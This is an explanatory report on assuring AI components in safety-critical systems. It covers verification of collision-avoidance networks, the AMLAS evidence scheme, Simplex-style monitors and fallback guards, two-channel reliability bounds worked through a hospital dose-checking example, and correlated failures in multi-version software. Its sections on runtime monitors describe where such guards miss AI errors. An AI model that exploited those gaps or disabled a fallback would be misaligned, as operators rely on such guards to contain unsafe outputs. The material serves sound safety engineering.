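| Prior confidence *c* | Any number of demands, before testing | *n* more demands after *n* clean | 10*n* more demands after *n* clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, prior confidence accounts for nearly all of the result. The assessor was already 95% sure that the component would never fail, and the test raises the probability of no failure in the next 10*n* demands by about one percentage point. With *c* = 0.5, that probability is only slightly above one half. The method is sound, but an assurance case that uses it depends almost entirely on the reasons for believing *c*.

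A single failure also shows that the component was not fault-free. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the method to test records that contain failures. The assessor then needs a more detailed prior, which divides belief about the failure rate among at least three ranges. With fewer ranges, any failure counts in the conservative analysis as very strong evidence that the software is almost completely unreliable.

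For conventional software, *c* comes from inspecting the design and code. A learned component offers no such basis. Bloomfield and Rushby regard proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" as speculative. Most learned components are also known to have faults, so their *c* is zero. For example, the developers of a scan reader that is right 97% of the time have seen it fail, so they know it has faults.

A developer might still claim that a component is free of one kind of failure. For example, an aircraft controller may sometimes choose a poor turn but never report "no conflict" when another aircraft is dead ahead. For a claim this narrow, *c* could be high, and a formal proof is the best way to justify it. Doubt would remain about the proof tool and whether the property is the right one.

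### How a verifier works

In a typical network, each node adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies an activation function. The most common one, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A tester runs the network on one input at a time, while a verifier takes a region of inputs, such as every distance between 1,000 and 2,000 feet, and calculates limits that the output cannot exceed for any input in that region.

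A toy network shows the method. It has one input, *x*, between −1 and 1, and two nodes that compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). Its output is their sum. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each node lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation gives an upper limit of 2, which is too loose because the two nodes can never both equal 1. The verifier therefore splits the input range at zero. When *x* is zero or positive, the second node is 0, and when *x* is negative, the first node is 0. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the 1.5 limit for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

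Splitting also makes verification slow. Every ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could in principle need 2^300 cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical verifiers tighten the limits to skip most of the splits. A run ends with a proof, a counterexample (an actual input that breaks the property), or no answer if time runs out.

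### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Researchers have tested these methods most thoroughly on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had computed the best advisory for each situation, but the table of results took up more than two gigabytes, which was a problem for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs.

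Because each input is a physical quantity, engineers can write safety requirements directly as conditions on the inputs and outputs. Katz and colleagues checked ten such requirements. They proved that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead, for all 42 networks on which they tested this requirement. Another requirement was that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. They proved this for 41 networks after four and a half days of computing and ran out of time on the other four.

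They also refuted two properties. The first required the network to repeat a previous "weak left" advisory or report "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation was large. The verifier found an input where it did neither. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The second property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and slow. It failed on 35 networks, but the team decided that this was acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so the fault was in the requirement.

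Katz and colleagues also tried to prove local robustness at five input points, for five sizes of change. A network is locally robust at a point if altering the input by less than a given amount does not change the advisory. At one point, the proof took six seconds for the smallest changes and about four hours for changes ten times as large. At another, the verifier found counterexamples for all but the two smallest sizes. A robustness proof applies only near the points checked, and it shows that the answer there is stable but not that it is correct.

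### From correct advisories to avoided collisions

Each of these properties concerns a single output, but an aircraft receives a new advisory every second, and a series of individually reasonable turns could still end in a collision. Ruling that out requires closed-loop verification, which includes the aircraft's movement in the analysis.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the whole system avoids near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft at the same height come within 500 feet of each other. They made the task easy for the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. They rounded the inputs to a grid, started from every possible collision and worked backwards to see whether any normal starting position could lead to one.

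Bak and Tran's search found a collision in less than a minute. In a particularly worrying case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. Most of the dangerous cases involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft using the system to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded version safe by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision.

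The paper also compares the method with random simulation. When the two aircraft started at different heights, a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 0.07 collisions on average, so more than nine in ten batches would contain none. By the rule of three, a batch with no collisions supports an upper bound of two collisions per million encounters. That bound is correct, but a collision can still occur even with perfect sensors, and a tester who saw only that batch would not know about it.

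A regulator would have to decide how much a counterexample matters. It refutes the property even if aircraft never meet at the speeds involved, because a proof must hold for every input, however unlikely. A failure rate depends on how often each case occurs, so a frequent, mildly bad encounter can outweigh a rare, terrible one. Some researchers now calculate rates with proof methods. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on the share of inputs for which three ACAS Xu networks violate a property. After an hour, the limits were less than 0.7 percentage points apart, but a gap of 0.7 points is seven times a probability of failure on demand of one in a thousand. The calculation also treats all inputs as equally likely, although some encounters between aircraft are more common than others. *Probabilistic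 Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) mostly improves on the limits of a different earlier tool.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a set of actions that earlier researchers had proved safe for unlimited time and checks that the network always stays within that set. The verifier therefore does not have to simulate the flight or analyse the aircraft's movement and the network together. However, someone must first have solved the safety problem by hand.

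Engineers can establish much more about a learned component when they have a complete specification, as they sometimes do in aviation. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained networks to reproduce simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance tables. They ran each network on every entry in its table and stored its mistakes in a small correction table that the system checks first. In their best designs, the network alone got at least 97% of the entries right, and with the correction table the system gets all of them right. The combination also takes up far less memory than the original table, almost a thousand times less for the horizontal system.

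The guarantee covers only the grid points, but real aircraft also fly between them. The full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than these. A system that matches its table perfectly will also repeat any mistake in it. Still, an assessor could defend a high *c* for this learned component, because someone has checked its answer at every grid point. The hospital cannot run this check because it has no table of correct orders for every possible patient.

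### What verifiers can handle in 2026

An annual competition gives the best picture of the field. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The table shows how many problems the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled with a proof or a counterexample.

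| Task | Parameters in the network | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Right kind of advisory in a given encounter | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Estimate is stable, moves in the right direction or stays in a given range | 62 of 62 |
| Power-grid control | 4,000 to 680,000 | Physical limits are not exceeded by too much | 68 of 69 |
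| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label survives tiny pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 36 of 45 |
| Large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Label survives changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |

Verification tools have improved much since 2017. Three tools settled every ACAS Xu problem, including those on which Katz and colleagues ran out of time, with less than two minutes allowed for each problem. A network's size alone is a poor guide to how difficult it is to verify. The largest network in the table has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet the tool settled all 18 of its problems, some of which allow only a single pixel to change.

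These fractions are not failure rates, because the CIFAR-100 contributors removed the images that a simple method could verify, to make the set harder. A set of networks trained to be easy to verify gives a better idea of coverage, because its developers ran the verifier on 10,000 images per network. Each colour value could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255, which nobody would see. The best network classified 84% of the images correctly, and the verifier could prove the correct answer stable for 66%, leaving about a third of the images with no guarantee.

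Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong verdict or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, the fourth-placed tool 94 times, and an unfinished newcomer 955 times. One cause is rounding in computer arithmetic, which Katz and colleagues had already warned could undermine their own proofs. An assurance case that cites a proof therefore needs evidence that the tool is reliable, or a second tool that reaches the same result. The second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, had no wrong verdicts in the main track, although its makers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would make it much less important who or what wrote the tool.

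### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

Every proof needs a condition on the inputs. For ACAS Xu, "the intruder is directly ahead" is a range of angles. For a car's camera, the condition would be "this image contains a pedestrian", which no one can write as a formula over pixel values, because people in raincoats, people in wheelchairs and people half hidden behind a van share no simple pattern of pixel values.

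Researchers therefore prove a narrower property, usually that tiny changes to the pixels of one labelled image do not change the label. Such a proof rules out some deliberate attacks and some effects of noise, but it does not cover an image of a different pedestrian, which differs in nearly every pixel. For traffic signs, the winning tool found counterexamples to even this narrow property in all 36 problems it settled, and no tool proved the property for any problem.

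Another set of problems in the competition uses changes with a physical meaning, such as movement of an indoor robot's camera. The best tools proved 93 of those 100 cases, but the movements are very small, such as 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees.

A more ambitious approach puts a second network in front of the first to generate images from a few meaningful numbers. In a model of an aircraft taxiing by camera, these numbers are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier can then analyse both networks as one, with the aircraft's position as the input. The competition's tools handled all 60 problems of this kind. Their proofs hold for generated images, so they apply to the real runway only if the generator can produce everything the camera might see, which nobody has proved.

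Text presents the same difficulty. One set of problems in the competition uses sentences put to medical chatbots and questions asking a chatbot whether it is human. A large language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies. For each sentence, the verifier checks a region that contains several paraphrases. It settled all 1,080 cases, proving the property in 418 and finding that it failed in 662. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers. The hospital's drafting function has a similar problem, because "this order would harm this patient" is no easier to express as a formula over the words of a medical record.

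### Evidence about data and training

Developers of such components can instead offer organised evidence about how they built them. The best-known scheme is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. NHS Digital's healthcare guidance is a supplement to it. AMLAS has six stages:

1. Describe the system, its environment and the safety requirements that fall on the learned component.
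2. Turn these into requirements that someone can test, covering both performance and robustness.
3. Collect data and justify them as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Train the model, and record the reasons for each choice.
5. Verify the model with data that its developers have not used, and with formal proof where that is possible.
6. Integrate the model into the system, and check in operation that the earlier assumptions hold.

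Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument for the assurance case. Together, these address the missing definition. A team cannot define a pedestrian, but it can use labelled examples in place of a specification. It can require pictures of children, of people in the dark and of people pushing prams, and then argue that the collection represents the people its cars will meet. A reviewer can challenge that argument by asking, for instance, why there are so few pictures of snow. In the hospital, the reviewer might ask how many test records mention an allergy only in a free-text note.

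AMLAS does not quantify any of this evidence, so an assessor cannot use it to work out how much complete data lower the pfd, or what value of *c* a well-documented training process justifies. Two teams could follow all six stages with equal care and produce components whose failure rates differ by a factor of ten. Littlewood and Strigini made the same criticism of recommended practices for conventional software. It is more serious for learned components because the reviewer has no design to read afterwards.

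The rule of three applies to test results from the verification stage only if the data follow the operational profile, and balanced data often don't. A team may rightly fill half of its test set with night scenes when only a tenth of the driving happens at night. It must then estimate the failure rates for day and night separately and weight each rate by that condition's share of the driving. The hospital would need to do the same if it added extra children's orders to its test. Its estimate of how often the AI drafts a harmful order would still come from counting failures, and the AMLAS evidence would help it argue that the orders it tested resemble those it will receive next year.

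## When can a simpler check guard the AI's output?

Testing and proof do not give the hospital a strict limit on how often its drafting function goes wrong, but for some errors it doesn't need one. If a short conventional program can recognise a dangerous output and stop it, the safety argument can rest on that program, and nobody needs to understand how the AI reached its answer. How well this works depends on what the program has to check and where its facts come from.

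### The Simplex design

Lui Sha, a computer scientist, described the basic arrangement in a 2001 paper called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Engineers know it as the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It works in three steps:

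1. An advanced controller, which nobody has verified, proposes the next action. Today this is often an AI.
2. A monitor tests whether the system would stay safe if the proposal went ahead.
3. If the test fails, a verified fallback controller takes over.

The fallback only has to keep the system safe, so it can be much simpler than the AI and much worse at the AI's task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on this arrangement.

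The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's own, illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast routine that may contain bugs sorts the list, and a slow, simple routine is the fallback. Checking that a list is in order takes a single pass, which is far easier than proving the fast routine correct. But checking the order alone is not enough, because a monitor that did only that would accept a list in which the fast routine had replaced every number with zero.

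According to *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025), an assurance case for an AI system guarded by a monitor and a fallback needs three claims: the monitor hands over control before the system becomes unsafe, the fallback can keep the system safe from that point, and neither the AI nor the monitor can disable the fallback. None of these claims concerns the AI's inner workings, so engineers don't have to verify the guard again each time a supplier updates the model.

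Researchers have since relaxed parts of the design. In the traditional version, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that retrains the AI while the fallback is in control and then returns control to it; one test case was an artificial pancreas. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace the advance proof of the fallback. They used neural networks to control groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and proved that the aircraft would not collide even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

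### Keeping a drone inside a geofence

Conventional navigation can track a drone, so the hard part of keeping it inside a geofence (a fixed block of airspace) is deciding when the guard should act.

Suppose that an AI flies a drone at up to 15 metres per second, and that the fallback can brake it to a hover at 3 metres per second squared. A monitor that waits until the drone crosses the fence acts too late. The distance it needs is

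*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time, *a* the braking rate and *e* the possible error in the measured position. With a reaction time of half a second and an error of 5 metres, this comes to 7.5 + 37.5 + 5 = 50 metres. The fallback must therefore take over 50 metres before the fence. At a steady 5 metres per second, 12 metres would do.

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) distinguish allowed states from safe states. A car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't in a safe state because no controller can prevent the crash.

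The monitor therefore tests, many times a second, whether the fallback could still stop the drone inside the fence after the AI's next command. If it could, the drone carries out the command. Otherwise, the fallback takes over from a state that passed the same test a moment earlier, so a drone that starts in a safe state stays in one, whatever the AI commands. A less intrusive guard changes the command as little as possible. Near the fence, it could cancel only the outward part of the drone's motion and let the AI keep flying the drone along the boundary.

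The guarantee holds only if the physical assumptions behind it are true. A gust stronger than the engineers allowed for, a failed motor or a jammed satellite signal can send the drone over the fence. The fence also doesn't protect people inside it.

Some F-16 fighters have a guard of this type to keep them from flying into the ground, and the human pilot is the unverified controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As his instructor shouted over the radio for the third time, the guard rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

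### Why a simple guard earns so much credit

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the strongest numerical argument for simple guards. The argument arose from the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant, which has two channels that can each shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of software, too many to claim that it is fault-free, so its target was a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 10⁻³. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler.

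Let *p* be the primary channel's pfd. Let *q* be the probability that the guard is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The pair fails only when both channels fail on the same demand. The proof then runs as follows:

1. If the guard is perfect, the pair cannot fail.
2. If the guard is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the primary channel does.
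3. The pair can then fail only if the guard is imperfect and the primary channel fails on this demand. For known values of *p* and *q*, a flaw somewhere in the guard tells us nothing about whether the primary channel will fail this time, so the two probabilities multiply.

The chance that the pair fails on a random demand is therefore at most

*p* × *q*

With *p* = 10⁻³ and *q* = 10⁻², that is one in 100,000. The second step already allows for the worst possible overlap between the two channels' failures, so the result doesn't depend on their failing independently. They often don't, because a demand that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. For systems that act continuously, the same reasoning applies with the primary channel's failure rate in place of *p*.

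The hospital can apply this bound to gross overdoses. In its calculation, the guard stops 500 harmful drafts a year out of 200,000 orders. If *q* is 1%, the bound is five gross overdoses a year, averaged over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the guard is perfect and lets none through and, on the worst-case assumption, a 1% chance that it lets through all 500, so the hospital shouldn't expect to see five in a given year.

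### What "possibly perfect" requires

A guard is perfect here if it never fails in the critical way, however long it runs, even if it has any number of harmless flaws. A claim of perfection covers the whole channel, including its sensors. Littlewood and Rushby say the developers must replace the channel entirely if final testing reveals a single failure.

Proofs, clean tests and extreme simplicity are all reasons to believe in a low *q*. Even a correct proof doesn't make a guard perfect, though, because it only compares the program with a specification that may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby considered values of *q* from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁴ credible, but admitted that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities.

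Testing also cannot tell a perfect guard from one that fails once in a billion demands. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore use the idea of a "quasi-perfect" guard, whose pfd is below some tiny number ε. If *q* is now the chance that the guard is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes ε(1 − *q*) + *pq*. For a reactor expected to face 100 demands in its lifetime, they suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁴, which gives a 99% chance that a quasi-perfect guard never fails. Quasi-perfection is a weaker claim than perfection, but successful tests support it more strongly.

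The formulas treat *p* and *q* as known, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and these beliefs can be correlated. If the primary channel keeps failing in tests, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and therefore also doubt a guard built from the same requirements.

Suppose the assessor thinks the requirements are equally likely to be sound or muddled. If they are sound, *p* and *q* are both one in 1,000, and if they are muddled, both are one in ten. *p* and *q* then each average about one in 20, and multiplying the averages gives about one in 400. But the average of *p* × *q* is one in 200, so multiplying the averages makes the system look twice as safe as the assessor's beliefs imply.

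Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term *C*, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assuming that such a fault always defeats the pair. The bound is then roughly *C* + *pq*. With *C* = 10⁻⁵, *p* = 10⁻³ and *q* = 10⁻², it is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing *p* and *q* to 10⁻⁴ each lowers their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total stays at about 10⁻⁵. Further work on the guard's code would then barely lower the bound, so engineers should look at what the channels share.

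They also report a method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that requires no assumption about how the two beliefs are related. The method multiplies the two bounds and adds the two doubts, so an assessor who is 95% confident that *p* is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *q* is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the pair's pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

### Guards that need AI to see

This argument requires a guard that might be free of faults. That is plausible if the guard can get its information without AI, as the drone's guard does. But a guard that must recognise pedestrians relies on a learned component with known faults, so its *q* is 1 and the bound *p* × *q* is just *p*. The guard may still prevent many accidents, but the bound does not reflect this.

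Keeping AI out of the guard's rules doesn't remove the difficulty if the guard still relies on AI for its data. Suppose a conventional program checks every manoeuvre of a self-driving car against the AI's map of its surroundings. Engineers might prove that the program never approves a path within a metre of a pedestrian on the map. But if the AI has left a pedestrian off the map, the program can approve a path that hits her, even though the proof is correct. Detection alone isn't enough either. In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, the sensors had picked up the victim more than five seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her.

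Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the guard its own sensors or separately trained perception. The guard could also do an easier job than the main system, such as drawing a wide safety box around every object without identifying it. They expect these measures to improve safety but see no way to show by how much, since two AI systems that check each other can still miss the same pedestrian.

Sometimes owners can change the task so that the guard no longer needs AI. A driverless shuttle bus on an isolated track does not have to tell pedestrians from lamp posts. Winther and Fredriksen propose a cable in the road for lane keeping, and radar or laser sensors with simple rules for avoiding collisions. They argue that with a separate safety function like this, bad behaviour by the AI makes the car less reliable, because it stops too often, but not dangerous.

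That seems right for a reactor or a fenced track, but too optimistic for ordinary roads. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million American accidents into 37 categories, and forward collisions are only part of that range. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. The guard has to detect the emergency and choose correctly between braking and swerving, even if the cause hardly matters in the last second because those are the car's only options.

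### False alarms and crude interventions

Winther and Fredriksen point out that a monitor that intervenes too readily will discard an unusual action even when it is better than anything a conventional controller would do. Where time allows, they prefer to let the AI act and watch the effect on the system, intervening only at the last moment. This suits a chemical plant whose temperature changes slowly, but would not suit the hospital, which cannot wait to see what an injection does.

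Late interventions also tend to be abrupt. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose AI correctly identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. To avoid this, the AI has to allow for the guard's behaviour, perhaps by taking a worse route around the harmless box.

Nuclear plants make emergency shutdowns rarer by adding a limitation system between the normal controls and the shutdown system. It brings the plant back into its safe range while the plant keeps running. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system. A car could similarly use a second AI that changes lanes early, so that the emergency brakes seldom have to act. This could work even if nobody can strongly assure the second AI, because it only has to make crude interventions like emergency braking rare enough to tolerate.

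False alarms can also be dangerous. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked exactly as its designers intended, so a claim that it was "perfect" might have been true even though it caused this failure.

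Suppressing alarms can be just as risky. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks would have revealed the fault much earlier, with little risk of false alarms.

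They therefore judge a guard by its total risk, which is the rate of missed failures times the harm each causes, plus the rate of false alarms times the harm each causes. When a false alarm could be serious, they ask for a probability of about 10⁻⁶ that the guard has a flaw that could cause one. About 10⁻³ may be enough if testing also shows that a flawed guard would rarely raise a false alarm.

### Plans, code and proofs

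Perception matters less when the AI produces something that a tool can examine on its own. A simulator can test a plan, and a program can check a schedule for clashes. As Bloomfield and Rushby say, how the AI arrived at the design then doesn't matter. If nine out of ten of the AI's plans were bad but the tool rejected all nine, the only harm would be wasted computing time.

But the tool must be able to judge the design. An AI might propose an aeroplane with different left and right sides, which an aerodynamic simulator built for ordinary aircraft may not handle. For some outputs, such as a strategy for a real-world conflict, there is no reliable simulator.

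Computer code allows a stricter check. The AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification, and a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it is very hard, so the checker can be small enough for experts to examine closely. Existing tools can also generate some monitors without AI, directly from a formal requirement, and these monitors are provably correct.

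Even with a proof, the specification may not match what people intended. Suppose the hospital asks an AI to write its dose-limit program and specifies that the program must never approve a dose above the limit. A program that rejects every order meets this specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The hospital can add that the program must approve every dose within the limits, but it must then specify what the program does when the record contains no weight. If someone has entered a limit in milligrams that should be in micrograms, the proof will guarantee only that approved doses stay within a limit a thousand times too high.

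AI can also help write the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a loop in which a language model translates requirements in ordinary language into formal ones, an analysis tool reports any errors, and the model tries again until the tool finds none. The tool can find contradictions and violations of stated properties, but it can't find a requirement that nobody thought of. If the same model writes both the specification and the program, both can contain the same misunderstanding, and the proof will show only that they agree.

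A person therefore has to judge the specification. Pharmacists could read it in plain language and try it on real cases, including past overdoses it should block and unusual but correct orders it should allow. Their review also has a miss rate, but they review one short document instead of 200,000 orders a year, and they can spend weeks on it.

### What the dose-limit program stops

Suppose each dose of an invented drug must be between 5 and 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A 60-kilogram adult may then receive between 300 and 900 milligrams, and the right dose for most such patients is 600.

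| Wrong order | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 6,000 mg instead of 600 mg | Blocks it |
| 60 mg instead of 600 mg | Blocks it, but would not if it had only an upper limit |
| 600 mg every four hours instead of every twelve | Passes it, unless there is also a daily limit |
| 850 mg for an adult with weak kidneys who should get 350 mg | Passes it |
| 600 mg for an adult who is allergic to the drug | Passes it |
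| 440 mg for a child who weighs 20 kg but whose record says 44 | Passes it |

In the last row, someone has entered the child's weight in pounds. The AI and the guard both read the wrong figure, so the program allows up to 660 milligrams when the true limit is 300. Littlewood and Rushby's *C* stands for this type of shared fault. A proof of the code would not reveal the error, but a simple comparison of the entered weight with the child's age or previous weight might.

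The hospital could add rules for daily totals, kidney tests and recorded allergies. Each new rule stops more errors, but it also makes the program longer and harder to call possibly perfect. The rules can't catch an allergy that appears only in a free-text note, because a guard would need AI to understand the note.

More rules also block more correct orders. If doctors deliberately and rightly go outside the limits in one order out of 100, the program will block about 2,000 correct orders a year as well as the 500 overdoses. Four out of five blocks would then be false alarms. Blocking isn't always safe either, because a patient who goes without a necessary drug may die. The hospital's fallback has to be a person who can write the order from scratch in time.

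Returning a blocked draft to the AI with the error message can turn an obvious mistake into one that looks reasonable, because the dose-limit program tests only part of what makes an order right. If it blocks 6,000 milligrams, the AI may next propose 900, which passes even though the patient needs 600. Trimming the dose to the nearest limit would have the same effect. Developers do return failed proofs to the AI this way, but a proof checker tests everything in the specification, so any answer that passes is acceptable by that standard.

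In the hospital's calculation, the guard lets 500 of the 1,000 harmful drafts each year through to the second model. Even a guard that applied its rules without error would let these drafts through, because they break none of the rules.

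## How much safety does a second, different system add?

The hospital's second model reads each order after the dose-limit program, and the calculation assumed that it catches four out of five of the remaining harmful ones. Owners of critical systems are often tempted to assume much more. If two different systems each fail once in 10,000 demands, and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in 100 million. Accepting that figure would spare the owners the enormous test normally needed to support it.

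Multiplying two systems' failure probabilities gives the probability that both fail only if the systems fail independently, meaning that a failure of one doesn't make a failure of the other more likely. Programs, people and AI models that work on the same problem rarely fail independently, because a case that one gets wrong is often hard for the others too.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

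In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. If there are only two versions and they disagree, there is no majority, but the disagreement can still trigger a safe response. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap controls disconnect if two programs differ by too much, and in a Swedish railway system, the signals turn red.

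These examples come from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), which tested the assumption directly. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

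The 27 programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 tests on which two or more programs failed together. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher could not explain them.

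Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected. They blamed casual classroom programming and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, they had removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that what matters is whether programs fail on the same input, which can happen even when their faults look quite different. The UCLA team had not published a test for such shared failures. Its 64-page specification also dictated algorithms, which left the versions less room to differ. This is one side's account of the dispute, but one result in it is hard to dismiss. A NASA-led group that had developed 20 programs much as UCLA did also rejected the hypothesis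 that versions fail independently, and one of the critics belonged to that group.

Diversity did improve reliability in Knight and Leveson's experiment. When three of their programs voted, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004, about 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly 0.000001, so an owner who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

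### Why separate teams fail on the same cases

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985, which Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies to AI. Let *t*(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on demand *x*. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Two teams work separately, so on any given demand *x* their chances of failure do multiply. Both versions fail with probability *t*(*x*)².
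2. Demands differ, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of *t*(*x*)² over the operational profile, written E[*t*²].
3. The variance of *t* is by definition E[*t*²] − (E[*t*])². Rearranging gives

E[*t*²] = (E[*t*])² + Var(*t*)

The term (E[*t*])² is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. Var(*t*) measures how much difficulty varies from one demand to another, and it can never be negative, so two such versions fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams have no contact. The two probabilities are equal only when all demands are equally hard.

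Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on the others. A single version then fails once in 1,000 demands. If the two versions failed independently across all demands, both would fail together once in a million. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of demands, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often. The rate is higher because one version fails only when the demand is hard, and the other then has a one in ten chance of failing too.

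The table keeps the single version's failure rate at one in 1,000 and changes only how concentrated the difficulty is.

| Share of demands that are hard | Chance that a version fails on a hard demand | Chance that two versions fail together | Reduction in failures from adding a version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 10% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times |
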